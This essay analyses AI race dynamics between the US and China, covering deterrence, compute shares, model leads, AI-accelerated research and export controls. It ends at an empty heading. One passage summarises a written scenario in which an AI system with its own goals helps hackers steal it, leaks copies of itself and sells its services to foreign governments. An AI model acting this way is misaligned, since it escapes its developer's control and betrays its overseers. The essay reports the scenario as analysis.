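Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for the United States racing to build superintelligence implies that China and Russia would have good reason to attack the American project before it finished. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see the project as a threat to their existence.

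They consider three ways the United States might avoid this. Its rivals might not realise how important the project was, but that contradicts the assumption that governments understand the stakes. The United States might keep the project secret, which they think is probably impossible. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, but then the United States could not be confident of winning.

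Nuclear weapons might not prevent an attack. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might judge that it could contain a limited strike on data centres or chip factories. The rival would weigh some risk of nuclear war against what it believed was the certain loss of its security.

They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side most wants neither to race, and races only because it fears the other will. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a government, racing alone 3, both racing 1, and holding back while the other races 0. If the government puts the probability that its rival will hold back at *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is more than one half. Inspections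 that raised *p* from 40 to 60 percent would therefore change its decision.

The result depends on the value of racing while the other side holds back. If it were 5 instead of 3, racing would always be better, and inspections would help only if they came with penalties. Katzke and Futerman give it a low value because the winner would have to survive an attack by its rivals, keep control of the system, and prevent whoever ran the project from taking over at home. A leader who was confident about all three would not see a trust dilemma.

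Their argument is also conditional. If Fearon is right that AGI will not cancel nuclear deterrence, the United States has less reason to race and its rivals have less reason to attack. But, as Mueller stresses, governments act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could still start a war.

### What would convince rivals that a leader will hold back?

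A leader could try to prevent an attack by promising not to abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a US promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning not to threaten their survival even if powerful AI made that easy. The promise faces a commitment problem, because the United States would have to make it while rivals could still resist and keep it after they no longer could.

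Patell and Guest divide this problem into two parts. The first is a power shift, in which a cost that restrains the United States today might seem trivial later. Suppose breaking its promise would cost the United States $1 trillion in lost trade and trust, but exploiting its lead would bring in $50 trillion. A government that intended to break the promise would still be happy to make it. The second is a type shift, in which the government's aims change. A sincere president might leave office or become more ambitious once domination looked achievable.

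Public pledges are weak evidence of restraint. Breaking one would damage America's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it.

Patell and Guest see more promise in what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling other countries very difficult or impossible. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe one technology that might help. They propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how the chip is used and can enforce rules. A group of governments could use such chips to require joint approval for large training runs. Or the leader could let a rival run the leader's best model on sealed chips in the rival's country, with no way to withdraw access later.

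The rival would still have to trust the chips. In this design, the chips could stop working unless they received regular software updates, perhaps every three months. If the leader alone controlled the updates, it could switch off its rival's AI. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could share control, and they want the whole design to be open to inspection. They think some version is feasible but acknowledge that it would be hard to protect from a determined government.

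Partial reassurance from a leader may be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get that advantage if so, and a 50 percent chance that it would then trample others. The rival's risk of being trampled is 12.5 percent. If American promises and safeguards halve the last probability, the risk falls to 6.25 percent. A rival that saw a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in a preventive war might attack in the first case but not in the second.

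The kind of restraint Patell and Guest describe would still let a leader dominate its rivals through a ban like Arden's. Rivals that cared only about survival might accept this and give up their best chance of sabotaging the leader. Those that wanted to keep the power to refuse would need a stronger guarantee, such as their own copy of the leader's best systems.

### What games and scenarios can show

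No government has faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so some researchers study the situation through role-playing games. In one, Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and technology companies competing over AI. In a 2024 paper, its organisers drew on 43 games they had run over four years. They found that AI races made the simulated world less stable, that players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them last, and that cybersecurity strongly affected how AI developed. These findings came from the facilitators' experience, so they are more useful for suggesting what governments should prepare for than for estimating how often it would happen.

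AI models can play many more rounds of a crisis simulation than people can. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models from different companies in charge of opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats, and more often escalated. Most of the threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would follow through. If governments behaved the same way, a MAIM threat would do little to deter rivals until someone had sabotaged a data centre. But this is weak evidence about governments, because a language model has no cities to lose and its training on how leaders behave comes from text.

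The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a written scenario rather than a game. In it, China steals the weights of the leading American model, and the US president later uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the leading company's computing power to a competitor. Before that move, one of the company's systems, which has goals of its own, helps Chinese hackers steal it. It later leaks copies of itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination. The lead disappears partly because the system helps rivals, a possibility that analyses of rival states can easily miss.

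A scenario like this can show that a sequence of events is coherent, and games can reveal options that planners had overlooked. Neither can show how likely those events are, because the designers decide how quickly AI improves, whether spies succeed and how much damage sabotage does, and experts disagree about these assumptions. If players attacked a data centre in 10 of 40 games, that would show how often those players attacked under those rules. Real leaders might act differently because they would have more to lose, worse information and months of argument with their own officials. Repeating the game would measure the players' behaviour more precisely without making the rules more realistic.

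## Measurements of how far ahead any developer or state is now

Researchers can estimate how far ahead the leading developer or state is from chip sales, customs records and test scores. By late 2026, their estimates put the United States very far ahead of China in computing power, but only about half a year ahead in released models. No company has had the best released model for long. It is harder to tell whether AI has started to speed up AI research, because the best evidence comes from models that companies have not released.

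### Most AI computing power is in the United States

Most public figures on computing power come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Segal's figures for May 2025, which give the United States about 75 percent of computing power and China about 15 percent, match Epoch AI's measurements of the performance of chip clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data up to July 2025 and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems.

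Epoch AI has since tried tracking the chips instead, using customs records and estimates of domestic production. According to the October 2026 result in its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes. China's share hasn't necessarily fallen from the earlier 15 percent, because the two methods count different things.

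Smuggling makes the Chinese figure especially uncertain. Epoch estimates that through 2025, smugglers brought in chips that could do as many simple operations per second as between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its median estimate, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million.

Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million were roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. China's share would then be about 10 percent on the median estimate, and between 8 and 15 percent across the range of smuggling estimates. These figures exclude foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. American rules generally permit such rentals, according to Epoch AI.

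Measuring power capacity instead gives a similar result. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 percent and assumes it will reach about 15 percent by 2031. This measure can overstate a country's share of computing power if its chips are less efficient, because they use more electricity for the same work.

China will find it hard to close this gap with its own chips. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese developers also have less money for chips, since the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic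 combined.

An interruption in chip supplies would probably hurt China more than the United States, since Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks. This weakens the hope, raised by the economic models, that an embargo would hurt the leader more than its rivals, although the result would depend on who refused to sell to whom.

A country's share of raw computing power is also only a rough guide to how much AI it can run, because memory and the connections between chips matter too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

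### No company uses more than about a tenth of it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five American developers was using in December 2025. The table's last column compares each estimate with a world total of 20 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Rough share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 9% |
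| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3% |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates this from their electricity use, their spending and reports about their data centres. Epoch gives each uncertain input a range, draws from those ranges many times, and reports the middle 90 percent of the results. It acknowledges that this involves some guesswork. OpenAI's estimated lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error. The world total includes chips that buyers had received but not yet installed, so each developer's share of working chips was probably somewhat higher than its share of that total.

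On the median estimates, OpenAI alone was using almost as much computing power as the whole of China, but far less than half of the world's total. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the computing power of the chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock of chips grew at that pace too and both trends continued, OpenAI's share would pass half by the end of 2029. The trends probably won't last that long. Epoch AI points out that once the top developers use most of the world's chips, their computing power can't grow much faster than chip production.

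OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some chip owners rent to their competitors. Google supplies Anthropic while building rival models, and SpaceX has rented capacity to both companies. If an AI developer tried to dominate the others, the owners of its data centres could therefore cut off its access without any government getting involved. Buying its own chips first would reduce that risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in doing so, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

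### The best released model changes every few weeks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times, starting when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, a little over three months.

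The number of these changes overstates how often one company overtook another, since a company can also replace its own leading model. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, counts only 12 changes between companies from March 2023 to November 2026. Some of the changes may also be due to measurement error. In Epoch AI's scores from June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3 points, interval 158.4 to 170.3) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (161.0 points, interval 158.2 to 169.2) were too close to tell with confidence which was better.

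The best Chinese model in the same data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was released on 19 May 2026 and scored 153.2, with an interval of 150.8 to 160.4. The first American model to score as high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag was almost exactly six months. Qwen was also about 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

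Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about the same amount. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 152.7. The Chinese developer Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro. Models small enough for a home computer are further behind. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the leaders by a year or less.

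According to Globaia, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 points by November 2026. At 14 points a year, the best score should have been only about 167. Part of the difference may not be real, because Epoch recalculates old scores whenever it adds models, which can shift them by a few points. If the rest is real, Anthropic gained roughly an extra half-year of progress over the summer and autumn. This could be the start of a faster trend or a single good model.

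### The same lag can be a small gap or an enormous one

As with the imagined rivals who always copied a year late, the size of the gap behind a six-month lag depends on how fast capability doubles:

gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
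| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

If the doubling time fell from four months to one, rivals four months behind would have to cut their lag to one month to keep the gap at a factor of two.

The calculation needs a measure of capability that doubles, and researchers don't have a very good one. The best known is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Globaia estimates that time horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, if a rival is six months behind, the leader's systems can manage tasks about 2.7 times as long. However, METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by April 2026.

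It's also unclear how much a factor of 2.7 matters. A system that can handle a two-day task isn't necessarily 2.7 times as dangerous as one limited to shorter tasks, and a hacker might need to succeed only once. The formula is more useful for showing how quickly the same lag could become much more serious.

### How followers keep the lag short

China is only six months behind the United States despite having perhaps a seventh of its computing power, partly because matching an existing model takes much less computing power than training the original did. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026, almost the same as GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

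DeepSeek could have saved this much by inventing better methods, by learning from published ones, or by training on the outputs of other companies' models. In this last method, which developers call distillation, a follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The follower can do this without stealing the stronger model's weights, and it can often buy the access it needs like any other customer.

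Test scores can't show whether a developer trained its model on a rival's answers, because such a model may score the same as one trained independently. The stronger model's owner can look for customers who ask suspiciously large numbers of similar questions. But outsiders usually can't inspect those records or the accused company's training data, so it is hard for them to check accusations of copying.

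Whether the lag would last depends partly on how much the follower copied. If Chinese developers rely heavily on the outputs of American models, American developers could lengthen the lag by keeping their best systems off the market, but they would give up a lot of revenue and might lose customers to a competitor. Withholding the models would make much less difference if Chinese developers rely mostly on their own research.

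When METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed details that it thought could speed up other developers. According to Globaia, forecasters at the AI Futures Project think China could probably steal the recipe for training an automated AI researcher and follow within a few months.

### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

RAND's condition for a self-reinforcing lead depends partly on whether better AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of how much research its own models do. Its automation index, as Globaia summarises it, divides the work of building models into 378 kinds of task and rates each on a scale from no AI to full automation. Claude "leads" a task if it takes a general request and does most of the work before a person approves the result.

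| Month in 2026 | Share of work that Claude led |
|---|---|
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

No part of the work was fully automated by August. Claude also did the rating. Its ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time, but a one-level difference can be enough to move a task into or out of the 26 percent. Staff members agreed exactly with each other only 35 percent of the time, so the levels must be rather vague.

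A company can also automate much of its work without speeding up very much, if the remaining work holds it back. Measuring the speed of progress directly is more informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its own documents when it released Claude Opus 5.5. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated about 1.7 times.

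METR had reason to be sceptical of Anthropic's judgment on this subject, because in May 2026 it had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported (METR 2026). METR objected to the size and wording of a staff survey, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could make research much faster before taking it over completely.

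Anthropic then let METR study its research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

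The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which its models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, or 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR added other companies' models to the data, the ratio fell to 1.4. The lower ratio might be more accurate if Anthropic had fallen behind in 2025 and was partly catching up, but it might be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models to do well on these tests.

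METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that people were still in control and mostly used the models as assistants. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight, because they came from informal polls and a twelvefold speed-up for employees need not speed up the company twelvefold.

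METR also pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement. Progress might also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make later progress look fast.

If the pace of progress did double, that could have been a single jump or part of a continuing acceleration in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Globaia reports that the data fit both. If the pace stays where it is, developers will make about two years' worth of progress in 2027, measured at the old rate. In the AI Futures Project's model, they would make four to five years' worth if the process were self-reinforcing. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months but said it had little confidence in that finding, having changed its mind several times during the study.

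Faster progress at Anthropic would increase its lead only if its rivals didn't speed up as well. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, so Anthropic may have no lasting advantage over it. Anthropic's lead over slower companies could grow more. A company six months behind would have trailed by about 7.5 points on Anthropic's index at the old pace, and would trail by 14.5 points at the new one.

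### The models outsiders can't test

Released models alone showed little sign of this speed-up, since their best score had risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024. thezvi thinks people looking only at those models could reasonably argue that the underlying pace hadn't changed. METR also had scores for unreleased models that Anthropic had built over the previous six months. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October.

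The time between public releases is an unreliable measure of a developer's lead, because developers can finish models months before releasing them. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one in October. The releases are six months apart, but the Chinese release comes nine months after the American company finished its model. If the Chinese company finished its own model in August, the real lag is seven months.

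The seven-week median has the same weakness. It measures how long each model stayed ahead of other released models, so it partly depends on when companies choose to release them. A company could have had the best model for a year without releasing it, and used it for research the whole time, while three others took turns at the top of the index.

METR's study covers only Anthropic, and readers cannot check much of it because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, took out most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR's researchers also disagreed about some of the findings. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free access to their models.

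Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

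## Recorded cases of cutting rivals off from technology and services

As well as keeping research secret, governments and companies withhold chips, minerals, banking services and the use of AI models to slow a rival down or make it change its policy. The economic models relied on assumptions about how well this works. Recorded cases give some evidence, though those involving AI are recent and still unfolding.

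### How control of a hub becomes power

Money, data and parts cross borders through networks, and many of these networks have a few hubs that nearly everyone uses. A bank gains most by joining the payment system that other banks already use, so the biggest system keeps growing. To compete, a better system would need many banks to switch at once. Farrell and Newman (2019) point out in *Weaponized Interdependence* that businesses build such hubs to save money, but a state with authority over one can use it against other states.

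The state can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. An ordinary embargo stops only the imposing country's own trade with the target, so the target can look for other partners. Exclusion from a hub also makes it hard for those partners to deal with the target.

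Farrell and Newman think a state needs two things to cut another country off from a network: physical or legal control over the network's hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that control. The United States had the hubs of the internet on its soil, and by one estimate 70 percent of the world's web traffic passed through northern Virginia. It spied on that traffic extensively. But it had committed itself to leaving online business mostly free of government control, so it had few legal means of making companies cut another country off. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

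*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Such an advantage falls short of dominance, because the disadvantaged country can still refuse the bargain.

### Iran's exclusion from SWIFT

SWIFT is a Belgian-based cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange cross-border payments. In the 1970s the American bank now called Citibank built a messaging system and hoped other banks would adopt it. European banks and Citibank's American competitors feared depending on it, so a group of them built SWIFT, which carried its first message in 1977. SWIFT spared them from depending on Citibank, but it became a hub that the American government later used for its own purposes.

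Governments first used SWIFT for surveillance. In 1992, SWIFT turned down a request for its records from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT could not easily refuse because it kept a copy in Virginia.

In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions were using SWIFT. In January 2012 an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance a nuclear weapons programme, and in February a Senate committee approved a provision that would let the US government punish SWIFT. In March the European Union, which had its own worries about Iran, banned SWIFT from serving targeted Iranian banks, and SWIFT then disconnected them.

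Nobody has clearly separated the effect of this cutoff from that of the oil sanctions Iran faced at the same time. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, but the European Union had also stopped buying its oil. FDD (2018), an American think tank that favours sanctions, quotes the former Treasury secretary Timothy Geithner as saying that the two measures together made it "much, much harder" for countries to pay for Iranian oil. The Government of Canada's *Iran in the Era of Financial War* also describes shortages of food and medicine, because exporters struggled to find banks that would handle legally exempt trade. More trade went through opaque intermediaries in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

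In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. During the talks, its foreign minister said the deal depended on whether Washington wanted to lift the sanctions. Reconnection to SWIFT was an important part of the bargain, and some Iranian banks rejoined in February 2016. Losing access had probably helped to change Iran's policy, but Iran kept a nuclear programme and got something valuable in return for limiting it.

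The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and threatened SWIFT again. Euromoney's *How long can Iran hold?* reports that SWIFT disconnected certain Iranian banks that November, calling the step "regrettable". This time Iran made no comparable concession, and from 2019 it exceeded the agreement's limits on enriching uranium. Cutting Iran off from SWIFT had been more useful to Washington when Iran could expect to regain access by making a deal.

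Iran does not meet the three-part test for being dominated, because it could still refuse what the United States wanted. Britain, France and Germany come closer. They opposed the renewed sanctions, and in January 2019 they created a company called INSTEX to support trade with Iran without using dollars or SWIFT, but they liquidated it in March 2023. Farrell and Newman had suggested that Washington might have struggled to act alone in 2012 if Europe had been firmly opposed, since SWIFT is based there. In 2018 Washington succeeded despite European opposition, and three rich, legally independent allies failed to reverse the outcome. This is somewhat weaker evidence of dominance because their own relations with Iran had worsened by 2023, and they may no longer have wanted to save INSTEX.

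Cutoffs and threatened cutoffs from SWIFT also led other countries to build alternatives. Russia began developing a system called SPFS in 2014, after the United States threatened to cut it off from SWIFT. In 2015 China launched a yuan payment system, which processed 97 trillion yuan in 2022 and 123 trillion in 2023, although some of that growth would have come from ordinary trade. Iran linked its banking system to SPFS, but the consultant Steven Terner saw no realistic prospect that Russia and China would soon build a joint system that gave Iran much relief. The leader can also act against the substitute, as the US Treasury did in November 2024 when it warned that it would aggressively target institutions that joined SPFS.

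### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines for making them. The rules also applied to foreign companies whose products relied on American technology. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later Washington tightened the limits to cover them. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, another chip made for the Chinese market, then allowed sales again that summer. Chinese regulators discouraged their companies from buying it. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

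By late 2026 the Trump administration was trying to close two ways round the export controls. wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes how buyers in other countries smuggled chips to China. In one case, according to an American indictment, smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers onto dummies, to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres, including some in Malaysia. New rules in November 2026 required American licences for exports of the most advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and made operators of data centres with American AI chips check their customers more closely. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) says the aim was to limit China's use of American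 chips to train its best models.

Enforcement has been slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. American officials asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, more than a year before the new rules. The government was also divided. The Commerce Department, unusually, noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted the order. The Treasury secretary had recently said that Commerce was holding up stricter controls. Trump replied that the commerce secretary had not wanted to damage relations with China. Such disagreements matter for Farrell and Newman's second condition, since a state may have legal power over a supplier and still hesitate to use it.

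Chips also make a weaker chokepoint than a service like SWIFT. A bank cut off from SWIFT can no longer send messages through it, but a data centre cut off from its chip supplier can keep running the chips it already has. Chip controls therefore work mainly by slowing the growth of a rival's computing power. Suppose the leader has seven times as much computing power as a rival and increases its own 2.5-fold a year. After two years, the leader would have about 44 times as much if the rival's computing power stayed the same, but only about 11 times as much if smuggling and domestic production let the rival double its computing power every year.

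The owner of rented computing power can cut off a customer at any moment. If data centres abroad obey the new rules, the United States will be able to shut Chinese developers out of machines they use every day. This would take effect much faster than a ban on selling them new chips.

Smuggling has made the controls considerably less effective. By Epoch AI's median estimate, it gave China about 50 percent more computing power than it would otherwise have had. Epoch's low and high estimates would put the gain at about 22 and 119 percent, if the rest of China's stock is held fixed.

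The chip controls have probably slowed the growth of China's computing power, but it is hard to say by how much. Chinese developers earned much less than American ones, so they could not have bought as many chips even without the controls. They also stayed within about six months of the best released models. The shortage gave them a strong reason to find methods that used less computing power, so some of the extra work the controls forced on them may have made them more efficient.

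China has not changed its AI policy to get the controls lifted. It called the November rules economic coercion and promised to defend its interests, without saying how. The controls do not meet the test for dominance, because China could partly reverse their effect through smuggling, rentals and its own production, and could withhold minerals that American industry needed.

### China's rare-earth licences

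Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says many people saw China's mineral controls of December 2024 as retaliation for tighter American chip controls. China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, and added much broader rules in October.

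| Introduced | What China restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | Ban and stricter checks on hold until 27 January 2027; licences still required, and no sales for American military use |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | Exporters still need a licence for each sale |
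| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery materials, and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

China's October rules copied the American practice of applying controls to products made abroad. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States had long done this with semiconductors, and that China was now doing it with rare earths. Such controls put pressure on foreign manufacturers and their governments, but they also give those governments a reason to look for other suppliers together.

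The licences left carmakers short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for about a week in May 2025. After the two presidents met in South Korea in October, China suspended its October rules for a year. Washington in turn suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. China therefore obtained a change in American technology policy, while four years of American chip controls have not obtained such a change from China. But the American change was temporary, and the main chip controls stayed in place.

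The threat did not stop the United States from tightening those controls in November 2026. A week earlier, China had extended the pause on its October rules, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Eight days after the new chip rules, it also extended the suspension of its older ban on minerals, so it did not immediately use the minerals to retaliate. Both extensions lasted only two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the second extension ran roughly to the end of the tariff truce. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, so the truce was not secure.

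The rare-earth licences have also hastened the search for substitutes. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs America's only large rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. But China's advantage is greater in refining and magnet production than in mining, and those industries take years to build up elsewhere.

Neither the United States nor China could dictate to the other in 2026, partly because each could withhold something the other needed. How long this lasts depends on how quickly each finds a substitute. If the United States built enough refineries before China could make advanced chips in large numbers, China would lose much of its leverage while the United States could still withhold chips. The reverse would happen if China caught up in chips first.

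### Who may use the strongest models

AI developers have restricted access to their models by nationality, competitor and capability. In July 2024, OpenAI blocked software developers in China from connecting to its models. In September 2025, Anthropic refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, even those based outside China.

The Chinese companies Alibaba and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, responded to OpenAI's ban by offering customers discounts or help with switching. The ban thus sent business to the competitors it was meant to hold back. Such bans can also be evaded through false accounts, and closing an account does not take back the answers it has already received. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers.

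In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX, which develops competing models, bought the AI coding toolmaker. Cursor could lose some customers without a popular model, but it had other suppliers, including its new owner. OpenAI could harm Cursor but could not control what it did. The announcement also gave anyone planning to build a product on one developer's model a reason to use several.

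These models are hubs only in a limited sense. A bank needs a payment system that other banks use, but a chatbot user doesn't need others to use the same chatbot, so customers can switch one at a time. The leading developer would have more power if its model were much better than the rest, or if companies built so much software around it that switching took years. It could also learn a great deal from what foreign ministries and companies asked its model, so the panopticon effect might matter sooner than the chokepoint effect.

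Restrictions by capability are different, because other companies may not yet sell what the customer is denied. In September 2026 OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. The usual reason for such a limit is safety, but it also lets the testers find weaknesses in their own computers before others can find and exploit them. A foreign government outside that group would have to wait for a competitor to build something similar, rely on its own experts, or ask for access.

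That request could give the developer or its government bargaining power until competitors caught up. During a fast intelligence explosion, even a short wait for the best defence against hacking could be dangerous.

### Attempts to depend less on foreign AI

China has gone furthest in replacing American models, and its developers can offer their own without permission from OpenAI or Anthropic. It has been much less successful with chips, because making them also requires advanced memory and machines from countries that restrict sales to it. Losing access to American models has therefore done China little lasting harm, but restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment still limit how many models it can train and how many copies it can run.

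The European Commission announced a plan in February 2025 for four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Even if five were built and each chip did the work of two H100s, the unit Epoch uses, they would equal a million H100s. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Europe would probably also have to buy most of the chips from Nvidia, so it would still depend on the United States for new ones.

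Depending on American chips is still safer than depending on an American model, because Washington can't easily switch off chips that Europe already owns. Open-weight models offer similar protection to countries too small to train their own. Once a hospital has downloaded one and runs it on its own computers, the developer can't withdraw it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that ran one on American chips would need both Chinese developers and American chip suppliers for improvements. If they cut it off, it could keep using the model and chips it already had, but its AI would slowly fall behind.

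This kind of independence would protect basic services better than it would preserve a balance of power. Governments could refuse a demand backed by a threat to cut off their AI, but they would be no closer to matching the leader in weapons research or hacking. They would also need skilled staff to run and repair the downloaded system themselves.

### What Washington did to its own companies in 2026

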